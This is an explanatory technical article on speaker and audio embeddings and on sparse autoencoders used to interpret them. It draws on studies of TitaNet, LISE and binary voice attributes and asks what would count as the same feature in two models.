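# Do interpretable features of one speaker or audio model appear in another?

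## What are speaker and audio embeddings, and how are features extracted from them?

Universality is the claim that independently trained neural networks represent the same features. A feature is a property of the input, such as the language of a recording or a burst of laughter. In speech processing, the claim applies to speaker models and general audio models. Speaker models condense a whole recording into one list of numbers that characterises the voice, while general audio models produce a new list every fraction of a second to capture how the sound changes. Each list is a vector that represents the input, called an embedding. The individual numbers in an embedding are rarely meaningful to people, so researchers train a second, much smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break each embedding into parts that people can often name. Whether the parts found in one speaker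 or audio model have counterparts in another is still largely unknown.

### One vector per recording

A digital recording is a series of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 a second for speech. Most speaker models start from a more compact description. Software cuts the recording into overlapping windows of about 25 milliseconds and measures the energy of each window in a few dozen frequency bands. The energy values for one window make up a frame.

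The x-vector network, which Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues describe in *X-Vectors* (2018), turns a variable number of frames into a vector of fixed length. Its first layers process each frame with its neighbours, up to 15 frames in all, and output 1,500 numbers per frame. A pooling layer then takes the mean and standard deviation of each number over the whole recording, so a three-second clip and a three-minute clip both produce 3,000 numbers. A further layer compresses these to 512. During training, two more layers use the 512 numbers to predict which of several thousand known speakers is talking. After training, engineers discard those two layers and keep the 512 numbers, called the x-vector, as the speaker embedding.

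Later models kept this outline. *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) replaced the plain mean and standard deviation with weighted ones, using separate weights for each channel because the frames most useful for identifying a speaker's vowels may not be useful for the consonants. *TitaNet* (Koluguri, Park and Ginsburg, 2021) took the layers before the pooling step from a speech recognition network. Both models output a vector of 192 numbers.

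The training objective changed as well. x-vectors were a by-product of ordinary classification, as *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) points out, whereas newer objectives act directly on the angles between vectors. ECAPA-TDNN and TitaNet both use an additive angular margin loss. The last layer holds one weight vector for each training speaker. Let θ be the angle between an embedding and the weight vector of the correct speaker, and φⱼ the angle to the weight vector of another speaker j. The loss for that recording is

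loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σⱼ e^(s·cos φⱼ) ) ]

The scale s sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in angle. The margin m makes the task harder by increasing the angle for the correct speaker, so the network learns to place recordings of the same person closer together and recordings of different people farther apart.

The main use of these embeddings is speaker verification, the task of deciding whether the same person speaks in two recordings. The standard score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings a and b,

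cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The system accepts the pair as one speaker if the score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold lets through fewer impostors (false accepts) and turns away more genuine pairs (false rejects). The equal error rate (EER) is the error at the threshold where the two rates coincide. With 2,000 genuine pairs and 50,000 impostor pairs, an EER of 1% means that some threshold rejects 20 of the former and accepts 500 of the latter. The procedure is still current: *Learning Multiple Utterance-Level Attribute Representations with a Unified Speech Encoder* (2026) reports cosine scores and EER on VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity speech taken from online videos.

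### A vector every 20 milliseconds

General audio models have no pooling step. HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021), for example, turns the raw waveform into one vector for every 20 milliseconds. It is trained without transcripts or speaker names. A clustering algorithm first sorts the frames of the training audio into 100 groups by acoustic similarity. Hsu and colleagues then hide stretches of ten frames and train the network to predict each hidden frame's group from the surrounding audio. Next, they cluster the network's own intermediate vectors into 500 groups and train again on these better labels. To predict well, the network must capture both how speech sounds and which sounds tend to follow others.

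Whisper, introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts 30 seconds of audio into a sequence of vectors, one per 20 milliseconds, and the decoder writes text from them. Radford and colleagues trained the two together to transcribe speech in many languages, translate it into English, identify the language and detect when nobody is speaking. Only the encoder matters here, because its vectors are the audio embeddings.

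| Model | One vector per | Numbers in the vector | Training data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x-vector | recording | 512 | about 7,000 speakers, mostly on the telephone | Snyder and colleagues |
| ECAPA-TDNN | recording | 192 | 5,994 speakers | Desplanques and colleagues |
| TitaNet | recording | 192 | 16,681 speakers | Koluguri and colleagues |
| HuBERT, base size | 20 ms | 768 | 960 hours of English audiobooks | Hsu and colleagues |
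| Whisper encoder, small size | 20 ms | 768 | 680,000 hours of web audio with transcripts | Radford and colleagues |

TitaNet represents ten seconds of speech as 192 numbers. For the same clip, HuBERT produces about 500 vectors of 768 numbers each, or about 384,000 numbers, at each of its 12 layers, so an embedding from such a model always comes from a particular layer. The small Whisper encoder also has 12 layers. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025), an overview of speech models, lists 87 million parameters for the Whisper encoder and 95 million for HuBERT. The two encoders are a natural pair for testing universality because they are similar in size and shape but were trained with very different objectives and data.

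A feature from a speaker embedding describes the whole recording, while a feature from a HuBERT or Whisper vector can be active for just a single cough. Any comparison between the two has to account for this difference first, for instance by noting only whether the HuBERT or Whisper feature was active anywhere in the clip.

### Why single coordinates are hard to read

Speaker embeddings are widely used, for example to judge whether a synthetic voice resembles its target, but according to *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (2025), "very little is known about what they actually encode". A single coordinate usually responds to several unrelated properties at once, so listening to the recordings on which it is largest tends not to reveal what it encodes.

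One explanation is superposition, the representation of more features than a vector has dimensions. Under this idea, each feature is a direction in the embedding space, and the vector is the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its direction. A 192-dimensional space can hold only 192 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

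Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a measurement along one direction also picks up about 31% of the strength of a feature in a neighbouring direction. If features are rare, neighbours seldom occur together, so the interference seldom does harm. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in toy networks but said it is unclear how far it generalises to real ones, so superposition in speaker embeddings is a working hypothesis.

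Mixed coordinates can also arise without superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of two features that lie along the two axes of a plane. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees makes each coordinate respond to both features, but the feature directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. Someone who looks only at the coordinates cannot distinguish this case from superposition. In both cases, the remedy is to look for the feature directions.

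### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE searches for those directions without labels. It rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set, the dictionary. Each direction belongs to one latent, a unit with its own activation on every input. For an embedding x with n numbers and an SAE with M latents, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the following form:

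encoder: z = ReLU(TopK(E(x − b) + c))

decoder: x̂ = Dz + g

reconstruction loss: L = ‖x̂ − x‖²

The M × n matrix E gives each latent a raw activation. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any negative number to zero. The columns of the n × M matrix D are the dictionary. The vectors b, c and g are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x over a large collection of embeddings. An older variant leaves out TopK and instead adds λ times the sum of the activations to the loss, which penalizes every active latent.

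For example, suppose n = 3, M = 5 and k = 2, the offsets are zero, and each row of E equals the matching direction in D. Each raw activation is then the dot product of the input x = (1.2, 1.6, 3.0) with its direction in D.

| Latent | Direction | Raw activation | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
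| 5 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The decoder adds 3.0 × (0, 0, 1) and 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), which gives the original vector, (1.2, 1.6, 3.0), with a loss of zero. Without TopK, latents 1 and 2 would stay active only because their directions overlap with that of latent 4. The sum would then be (2.4, 3.2, 3.0) and the loss 4. The limit of two active latents removes this interference. An SAE without TopK has to learn offsets to remove it. Here, an offset of −1.6 on latents 1 and 2 would set both to zero.

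Reconstructions of real embeddings are less exact. For x = (1.3, 1.6, 3.0), TopK keeps the same two latents, with activations 3.0 and 2.06, and the reconstruction is (1.236, 1.648, 3.0). The loss is 0.0064 because TopK removed a small contribution from latent 5.

This procedure does not name the latents. To name latent 4, a researcher collects the recordings on which it is most active, listens for what they share, and, if they share something, writes down a label such as "hoarse voice". (Terminology varies. Peng and colleagues call the latent itself a feature and the property it tracks a concept.) A low loss is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Shi and colleagues stress that researchers can read a feature's value from a vector without having found the feature's true direction, and can find that direction even if the network does not use it.

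### Why coordinate 7 of one model has nothing to do with coordinate 7 of another

ECAPA-TDNN and TitaNet both give 192 numbers, so it is tempting to line the two lists up. The numbering means nothing, however. Let R be a rotation, that is, a matrix with RᵀR = I. For any two embeddings a and b,

(Ra) · (Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = a · b

and since the same holds for a vector with itself, lengths do not change either. Every cosine similarity stays the same, and so do every verification decision and the EER. The coordinates, meanwhile, can change completely. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. After a quarter turn they are (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), still with a cosine of 0.6, but the first coordinates have gone from 1 and 0.6 to 0 and −0.8.

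Training with an angular margin loss does not determine the embedding's coordinate axes, because the loss depends only on the angles between embeddings and speaker weight vectors, and rotating both together leaves it unchanged. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point about networks in general. If an invertible matrix M is applied to an embedding and undone in the next layer's weights, the result is an identical model with different coordinates. They say such a space has no privileged basis, and their examples include the main vector stream of transformers, the architecture of HuBERT and Whisper. In the x-vector network, a ReLU follows the embedding layer during training and acts on each coordinate separately, which may give the axes some meaning. Their order is still arbitrary, since swapping coordinates 7 and 300 along with their weights does not change the network's output.

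If model B's embeddings were an exact rotation R of model A's, every SAE direction d found in A would have a counterpart Rd in B, and the two latents would have equal activations on every recording, although their positions in the two dictionaries would be unrelated. Real models differ in architecture, data and often objective, so their embeddings are not exact rotations of each other. How much of the correspondence remains has to be measured, and the result depends on how similar two latents must be to count as the same. Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025) trained SAEs on TitaNet embeddings in *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, but left the comparison with other speaker models to future work.

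A dictionary may hold thousands of latents, and someone has to find out what each one responds to. If latents correspond across models, researchers could reuse one dictionary's labels for the next and save a good deal of work.

Audits for bias are a harder case, because models with similar benchmark scores may fail differently. *Speech After Gender* (2024) compares two ECAPA-TDNN models from different software toolkits, with EERs of 0.80% and 0.92% on VoxCeleb1. On recordings of speakers who vary their vocal texture, the EERs were 29.00% and 21.52%. An auditor would want to know which properties of the voice each model relies on, including properties nobody thought to list beforehand. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for this kind of search. If the features found in one model don't appear in others, the auditor has to repeat the search for every model.

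Steering, or changing a latent's activation by hand to see the effect, has the same limitation. An engineer who has found the direction for background noise in TitaNet cannot use it to steer an ECAPA-TDNN embedding, even though both embeddings have 192 dimensions. The engineer would first have to find the matching direction in ECAPA-TDNN, if there is one.

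## What do interpretable features of a speaker embedding look like?

The TitaNet study by Pluth and colleagues is the most direct look at the features an SAE extracts from a speaker embedding. They used a version of TitaNet adapted to telephone speech and collected about 1.1 million embeddings from about 29,000 speakers. They then trained SAEs with 100 to 1,200 latents, a range that runs from fewer than the embedding's number of dimensions to about six times that number.

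### A latent for Spanish and a latent for hold music

In the dictionary with 200 latents, where k = 20 latents can be active at once, one latent marks Spanish speech and another marks hold music, which callers hear while waiting. Pluth and colleagues used precision and recall to measure how well each latent picks out its property. Precision is the share of recordings activating the latent that have the property, and recall is the share of recordings with the property that activate the latent. The last three columns below convert their percentages into counts for 1,000 recordings that have the property.

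| Latent | Precision | Recall | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.2% | 95.5% | 955 | 45 | about 8 |
| Hold music | 92.3% | 99.1% | 991 | 9 | about 83 |

Language can help a speaker model tell people apart, because most people speak the same language in all their recordings. *Human-like cross-language generalisation in deep neural speaker embeddings* (2026) reports that similarity scores were sensitive to language switching in every model tested, although the models still recognised voices across languages fairly well. A language feature in other speaker models is therefore plausible, but the finding concerns scores computed from whole embeddings, so it does not show that an SAE would isolate such a feature.

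Hold music differs because it isn't a property of a voice. TitaNet outputs a vector for any sound, and music presumably maps to a region of the embedding space that speech rarely occupies. Both latents therefore describe something that a recording either contains or lacks.

No latent marks English. If most of the calls were in English, the SAE's offsets are a likely explanation. The decoder adds the same vector g to every reconstruction without using an active latent, so g can carry whatever nearly all recordings share. The SAE then needs latents only for exceptions, such as Spanish. If this explanation is right, a dictionary trained on calls from Mexico would lack a Spanish latent instead, even with the same TitaNet model. The lack of an English latent is therefore poor evidence that the embedding does not represent English, and a researcher who compares two dictionaries has to check what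 nearly all the recordings in each one's training data share.

### Larger dictionaries split the Spanish latent

When the dictionary reaches about 300 latents, the single Spanish latent splits into two, one for Spanish spoken by men and one for Spanish spoken by women. This is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one broad latent as the dictionary grows. Researchers had already seen it in SAEs trained on language models.

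The TopK rule is one reason an SAE may learn a single latent for a combination of properties, such as "Spanish" and "male". Suppose these two properties are perpendicular directions p and q, each of length 1, and a recording contains both at strength 1. With a separate latent for each, the SAE uses two of its k active latents to represent p + q. A combined latent in the direction (p + q)/√2, with activation √2, gives the same vector and uses only one. The SAE can then use the other active latent for another property, which lowers the reconstruction loss. Each combination takes up a latent in the dictionary, so a small dictionary has little room for combinations, but a larger one can include the common ones.

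Splitting makes "Is there a Spanish feature?" depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose 5% of recordings are in Spanish, half of them by men, and each latent is simply on or off. The correlation between a perfect Spanish latent and a perfect male-Spanish latent is then

√[ (0.025 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.975) ] ≈ 0.70

Two SAEs trained on the same TitaNet embeddings, one with 200 latents and one with 300, could seem to give different results for Spanish even though both separate it well. A comparison between TitaNet and another speaker model would have the same problem, in addition to any real difference between the models.

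### Steering a speaker embedding

Pluth and colleagues also steered the language and music features. Changing the activation of latent j from zⱼ to a chosen value z′ⱼ moves the reconstruction along one direction of the dictionary, because the decoder is linear:

x̂′ = x̂ + (z′ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of latent j. A researcher can also add the same difference to the original embedding,

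x′ = x + (z′ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ

which keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. A steered language model writes different text, but a speaker model has no such output. The effect shows up only in the vector and in its similarity to other vectors.

A made-up example shows why this matters for verification. Let a bilingual speaker's voice be a vector s of length 1, and let Spanish add 0.75d, where d has length 1 and is perpendicular to s. The speaker's English recording then has the embedding s, and the Spanish one has s + 0.75d. Take two other people, both recorded in Spanish, whose voice vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.2. Setting the Spanish latent to zero changes the scores as follows.

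| Pair of recordings | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, English and Spanish | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Two people, both in Spanish | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Before steering, one person's embeddings are less similar when they switch languages, and two strangers' embeddings are more similar when they speak the same language. Real embeddings would give a less tidy result, because the Spanish direction may not be perpendicular to the directions that distinguish speakers. Removing it could then also remove some information about the speaker's voice.

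Pluth and colleagues left a comparison with other speaker models to future work, and that comparison does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. The most closely related later work covers other kinds of embedding or other questions. For example, *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains a TopK SAE on one vector per recording and predicts the speaker's accent from the latents, but the vectors come from codecs, networks that compress and reconstruct audio.

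### The objection that voices vary continuously

In *LISE*, Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are the wrong tool for speaker embeddings. They say a large sparse dictionary suits language because language contains thousands of discrete units, such as words and names. Listeners have far fewer ways to describe a voice. Two earlier lists that *LISE* cites contain 24 and 44 descriptors. These descriptors are also matters of degree, so a voice can be anywhere between "dark" and "bright".

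The argument combines a claim about number with a claim about continuity. The continuity claim is weaker than it looks because SAE latents are not binary, although Wu and colleagues associate SAEs with binary representations. A "bright" latent could have an activation of 0.3 for one voice and 2.1 for another.

Continuity does cause trouble indirectly. Every voice has a pitch, so a latent that measured pitch would be active on every recording and always take up one of the k places. Activations also cannot be negative, so the SAE would need an offset or a pair of latents to represent both high and low voices. It might also split the pitch scale into ranges and give each its own latent. A researcher would then find latents for "high female voice" and "low male voice" but none for pitch itself.

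Something similar happens in a variational autoencoder, a related kind of network that learns a compressed code for speech without labels. *Exploring the multidimensional representation of unidimensional speech acoustic parameters* (2024) found that when an acoustic quantity such as fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch, clustered around several typical values, the network encoded the clusters in separate dimensions. It also had directions for the variation within each cluster. This shows that one continuous quantity can end up as several features, though it is only an analogy because the network was neither an SAE nor a speaker model.

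Pluth and colleagues concede that pitch, emotion and speaking rate are continuous.

### LISE: 35 components in place of a large dictionary

Wu and colleagues propose an alternative, Listenable Interpretable Speaker Embeddings (LISE). It rewrites a speaker embedding e with d numbers as a weighted sum of K components,

ê = Wc, with c ≥ 0

where the columns of the d × K matrix W are the component directions and c holds the weights. Training minimises

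L = ‖e − ê‖² + λ‖WᵀW − I‖²

with λ = 0.05. The second term squares and adds up all the entries of WᵀW − I. It is zero when the components are perpendicular and have length 1, so it pushes them apart. Wu and colleagues forbid negative weights so that one component cannot cancel another, which would make both hard to interpret.

LISE is closer to an SAE than the objection suggests. If the components are exactly perpendicular and of length 1, the loss for one embedding becomes

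‖e‖² − 2 Σₖ cₖ(wₖ · e) + Σₖ cₖ²

and each weight can be chosen separately. The best choice is cₖ = max(0, wₖ · e), which is a ReLU applied to a dot product. That is the encoder of an SAE without offsets or TopK, and with the same directions in the encoder and decoder. The real differences are the size of the dictionary and the demand that its directions be nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular directions leave little room for feature splitting, since "Spanish, male" and "Spanish, female" would normally lie close together. They also limit the dictionary to at most d directions, so LISE cannot unpack features held in superposition.

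Wu and colleagues fitted LISE to two speaker models from the SpeechBrain toolkit, an x-vector network and an ECAPA-TDNN. They first averaged each speaker's embeddings in the VoxCeleb2 training set, which left 5,994 vectors. Averaging suits a method aimed at voices, but it blurs anything that changes between recordings, so a LISE component for background music, for example, would be hard to learn.

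They tried between 5 and 50 components and chose 35, because the EER on x-vector embeddings fell quickly up to about that number and then levelled off. The table shows the EER on a standard VoxCeleb1 test, using cosine scores computed from the decomposed embeddings, and listeners' accuracy in a test described below. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variance as possible, and allows negative weights.

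| Method | EER, x-vector | EER, ECAPA-TDNN | Listeners' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 2.30% | 1.80% | – |
| LISE | 3.08% | 2.10% | 83.9% |
| PCA | 3.02% | 3.28% | 59.1% |
| Binary embeddings | 3.34% | 2.50% | 49.0% |

In relative terms, the EER rises by about a third on x-vector and a sixth on ECAPA-TDNN. Wu and colleagues call this loss of accuracy negligible. It is modest for a reduction to 35 numbers, but it would matter in a deployed system. Their ECAPA-TDNN baseline is weak. *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials* (2025) reports an EER of 0.90% for SpeechBrain's pretrained ECAPA-TDNN on the same test set, half the 1.80% in *LISE*. Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

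### What the listeners heard

The listening test is the most valuable part of the LISE study, because most work on interpretable speaker embeddings doesn't test whether listeners can hear the features. For each component, Wu and colleagues ranked the 5,994 speakers by weight. Participants first heard the three speakers with the highest weights and the three with the lowest, and were told which group each belonged to. They then heard two or three new speakers, drawn from the next three at either end of the ranking, and assigned each to a group. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Each of the 25 participants made 95 judgments over the 35 components.

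With LISE components, every participant scored between 73.7% and 91.6%. Participants reached at least 70% accuracy on 32 of the 35 components, compared with four for PCA and none for the binary embeddings. Some also described what the speakers in a group had in common. They described the five most accurately judged components as "Slower-paced female", "Deep resonant voice", "Young female, rapid tempo", "Bright youthful female" and "Male, creaky voice".

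Four of those five descriptions mention the speaker's sex. A listener could have done very well on such components by noticing only that one group was female and the other male, without hearing tempo or brightness. Repeating the test with women compared only with women, and men only with men, would show how well listeners do without that cue.

The test also provides little evidence of continuity, which the objection depends on. Participants heard only speakers from the two ends of each ranking and answered yes or no, so the experiment does not establish that a weight halfway up the scale corresponds to a voice that sounds halfway between the extremes. A latent that was on for the top speakers and off for the bottom ones could have passed the same test.

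The binary embeddings were at a disadvantage here. A dimension that is either 0 or 1 does not rank speakers who share a value, so its "top three" may be an arbitrary choice from a large group. Wu and colleagues also picked the 35 of 512 binary dimensions whose removal hurt verification most, and these are not necessarily the easiest to hear.

*LISE* does not state whether the components in the listening test came from the x-vector network or from ECAPA-TDNN. The number 35 came from the x-vector results, so the x-vector network is the more likely source. Either way, the 83.9% applies to one set of components, and listeners did not compare components from the two models.

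Three of the 35 components capture language patterns. Wu and colleagues treat this as contamination from non-English speakers in a collection they had assumed to be English, and they recommend repeating the work on strictly monolingual data. The result is interesting for the question of universality because Pluth and colleagues also found a language feature in TitaNet, using a different method and different recordings. Language has therefore appeared as a separate feature in at least two speaker models. It is unknown whether any of the three components marks Spanish.

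### Earlier work with binary attributes

The binary embeddings in the comparison come from research that began before SAEs were applied to speech and was intended for use in court. A forensic expert who reports a similarity score from a neural network cannot say which properties of the voice produced it. Ben-Amor, Bonastre and colleagues (2023), in *Describing the phonetics in the underlying speech attributes*, represent each recording by 205 bits, each showing whether the voice has a particular attribute. Ben-Amor, Bonastre and van der Vloed (2024) explain in *Forensic speaker recognition with BA-LR* that the network is an ordinary speaker model with a new last layer that pushes many outputs towards zero. After training, they set every output below 0.0001 to 0 and all others to 1, and drop the attributes that are never present.

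To compare two recordings, the method computes a likelihood ratio for each attribute: the probability of the observed pair of bits if the speaker is the same, divided by its probability if the speakers differ. The attributes are treated as independent, so the overall ratio is a product,

LR = LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LR₂₀₅

and its logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute. An expert can read off how much each attribute contributed. A shared rare attribute counts for more than a shared common one, just as a rare genetic marker does in a DNA comparison. The name for this frequency is typicality, which Ben-Amor (2024), in *Deep modeling based on voice attributes for explainable speaker recognition*, defines as the share of speaker pairs in a reference population that have the attribute in common.

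The 205 bits are less accurate than an ordinary embedding, with an EER on VoxCeleb1 of 3.7% rather than 1.37%. Ben-Amor later trained a binary autoencoder on existing embeddings, which turned 256 numbers into 512 bits and lowered the EER to 2.22% with cosine scoring. Wu and colleagues rebuilt this autoencoder for their comparison. It closely resembles an SAE, since it learns a larger code without labels of voice traits and a decoder reconstructs the embedding from that code. The main difference is that each unit must be 0 or 1.

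Like latents, the attributes come without names. Ben-Amor and colleagues measured 88 acoustic variables, such as pitch and loudness. For each attribute, they trained a decision tree to predict from these variables whether the attribute was present. Accuracy on the training data ranged from 60% to 97%, and rarer attributes were easier to predict. This shows that the attributes have some acoustic content, but according to the paper, human experts still have to turn the spectral measurements into a label like "hoarse voice".

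In *Using gender, phonation and age to interpret automatically discovered speech attributes*, Millot, Ponchard and colleagues (2025) tested the attributes against traits that people have names for. This is the best available evidence on the continuity objection, because one of the traits is a clear category and the other two are matters of degree. They collected 519 short extracts from 79 French speakers for training and testing. Three experts labelled each extract's phonation as creaky, breathy or modal (ordinary voicing). Decision trees then predicted each trait from all the attributes, and again from only the five or ten most useful ones.

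| Trait | Guessing | All attributes | Best five | Best ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, two classes | 50% | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| Age, three classes | 33% | 45% | 48% | 60% |
| Phonation type, three classes | 33% | 49% | 36% | 41% |

Gender is encoded in a handful of attributes, and a decision tree of depth two reached 88% when predicting it. Predictions of phonation type, by contrast, get worse when only a few attributes are available, so that information is apparently spread over many. Millot and colleagues attribute this to phonation type being continuous, with no clear threshold at which a voice becomes breathy.

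That explanation does not fit age well, because age is also continuous, yet its prediction improved when the tree used fewer attributes. The test set was also small, with 86 extracts from 16 speakers, so the gap between 36% and 41% amounts to about four extracts. Creaky voice comes and goes within a sentence, and a three-second extract may miss it. Most importantly, a binary attribute cannot record how strong a property is. The experiment shows that binary attributes represent phonation poorly, and an SAE with graded activations might do better.

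Studies of ordinary speaker embeddings show a partly similar order. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) reviews these studies and reports that gender is the easiest trait to predict, followed by accent and then age. It also reports that traces of accent are spread over multiple dimensions.

### Does the objection hold?

Wu and colleagues compared PCA, binary embeddings and a method supervised with labels for gender and nationality. They never trained an SAE, so they argued against sparse dictionaries without testing them. In *Functionnally-grounded evaluation of dimensional interpretability in sparse speaker representations*, Saget, Dugué and colleagues (2026) trained many speaker representations of varying sparsity with three SAE designs: TopK; SPINE, which *SPINE* (2017) introduced to make word embeddings readable; and DINE, originally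 a method for embeddings of the nodes in a network. They concluded that sparsity and orthogonality are comparable strategies for making speaker representations interpretable.

That result counts against the claim that sparsity is unsuitable for voices, but "functionally grounded" means that the benchmark uses computed scores in place of human judgments. A representation could score well and still mean nothing to a listener. One of the scores, MI-DCI, uses labelled data to measure how far each dimension is tied to a single trait. Saget and colleagues recommend it because it agreed with typicality. In an earlier talk, *Advances in measuring the interpretability of speaker representation spaces*, Saget (2025) complained that each method brings its own definition of interpretability. That problem remains, because Saget and colleagues evaluated SAEs without listeners, and the work by Wu and colleagues,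 which did use listeners, did not include an SAE.

The TitaNet results also leave the matter unsettled. One latent has 99.2% precision for Spanish, which refutes the broad form of the objection, that SAEs are unsuitable for speaker embeddings. But language and hold music are the easy cases. The objection concerns breathiness, brightness and tempo, and Pluth and colleagues report no latent of comparable quality for those.

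The numbers of active parts also differ less than the two camps imply. The 200-latent TitaNet SAE describes a recording with at most 20 non-negative numbers, and LISE describes a speaker with at most 35. The SAE can use a different 20 for each recording, which helps with rare, distinct properties, while LISE uses the same 35 for everyone, which helps with qualities that every voice has to some degree. A speaker embedding probably contains both kinds. In *Interpreting the Dimensions of Speaker Embedding Space*, Huckvale (2025) found that principal components poorly described the space of 192-dimensional embeddings of 10,000 speakers, which is another reason to doubt that any small set of axes is enough.

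The choice of method affects what kinds of features there are to compare across models. Features that are either present or absent, such as Spanish speech, can be tested clearly by checking whether a latent in each model is active on the same recordings. With graded qualities, two models may capture the same range of voices but divide it at different points or along different axes, so that no single latent in one closely matches a latent in the other.

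In the LISE study, Wu and colleagues nearly ran such a test. They fitted 35 components to an x-vector network and 35 to an ECAPA-TDNN, using the same 5,994 speakers for both, but did not match the two sets. Correlating the weights across speakers would have shown whether a "deep resonant voice" component in one model has a counterpart in the other, and would have required no new recordings.

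## What would count as the same feature in two models?

Correlating the LISE weights of an x-vector network with those of an ECAPA-TDNN would show whether two components rank speakers in the same order. It would not show whether removing them changes verification scores in the same way, or whether listeners would describe them in the same words. "The same feature" can mean at least five things:

- The two latents fire (have an activation above zero) on the same recordings.
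- Their activations rise and fall together.
- Their directions correspond under one alignment map, a function that converts one model's embeddings into the other's.
- Steering them has the same effect.
- People give them the same description.

The claims become more ambitious from top to bottom. Latents that fire together are enough for someone who only wants to find Spanish calls, but reusing one model's labels for another requires descriptions that are accurate in both. Each claim can hold without the one below it, and some don't imply the one above.

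### From firing together to sharing a description

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, compare firing patterns by their intersection-over-union (IoU). For latents a and b,

IoU(a, b) = (number of inputs on which both fire) / (number of inputs on which at least one fires)

The result is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for latents that never fire together. Inputs on which neither fires do not count. For the strength of the activations, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation,

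r(a, b) = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[ Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (bᵢ − b̄)² ]

where aᵢ is the activation of latent a on recording i and ā is its mean.

Suppose two latents fire on the same four recordings out of ten, with activations 1, 2, 3, 4 in one model and 4, 3, 2, 1 in the other. Their IoU is 1, but the correlation between their activations over those four recordings is −1. Over all ten it is 0.5, because both latents are silent on the other six, and with 96 silent recordings it would be 0.66. A moderate correlation between two rarely active latents may therefore reflect little more than a shared firing pattern. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem in language models, which can select the same latents for a word but give them unrelated strengths.

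Perfectly correlated latents can still have different directions. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove this with an embedding that always contains two perpendicular directions in equal strength. If two latents each take one of these directions, their activations are identical but the cosine of their directions is zero. Similarly, if every Spanish telephone call in a collection came over a line with a faint hum, a Spanish latent in model A and a hum latent in model B might have the same activations throughout. An alignment map fitted on more varied recordings would send A's Spanish direction somewhere other than B's hum direction.

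Two latents can also have the same direction but never fire together. Suvorikova and colleagues describe such a pair, in which one latent fires when the strength is at most 2 and the other when it is above 2. An SAE that divides a graded quality such as brightness into ranges could produce latents like these.

Researchers have to use the same alignment map for all latents, because a separate rotation for each latent could match any direction to any other. Even a single linear map between two 192-dimensional spaces can send 192 linearly independent directions to any targets, so researchers also have to test the map on latents that weren't used to fit it.

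Steering can have different effects in two systems even when their directions correspond, because the effect depends on what each system does with the embedding next. Suppose an alignment map sends system A's Spanish direction exactly to system B's. If A compares embeddings by plain cosine, but B first deletes directions that vary between recordings of the same person, removing the Spanish direction may change A's scores but not B's. Suvorikova and colleagues give a more extreme case within one model: two directions with a cosine of 0.98 can push the output in opposite ways if the next step ignores everything they have in common.

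Pluth and colleagues measured steering in a way that would work across speaker models without an alignment map. They took an embedding's cosine similarity to the average Spanish embedding and subtracted its similarity to the average English one. Deactivating the Spanish latent lowered the mean score for Spanish clips from 0.160 to −0.520, well below the mean of −0.091 for real English clips. The score probably fell that far because "deactivating" meant setting the activation to −1 instead of 0. A comparison of two models would also have to match the size of the intervention, or a larger intervention could look like a stronger feature.

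Two latents from different models can have the same steering effect but get different descriptions. For example, removing either one might lower the similarity between two Spanish speakers by the same amount. But if the clips that activate one latent most strongly all come from women, while those for the other come from both sexes, a listener may label the first "Spanish-speaking woman" and the second "Spanish".

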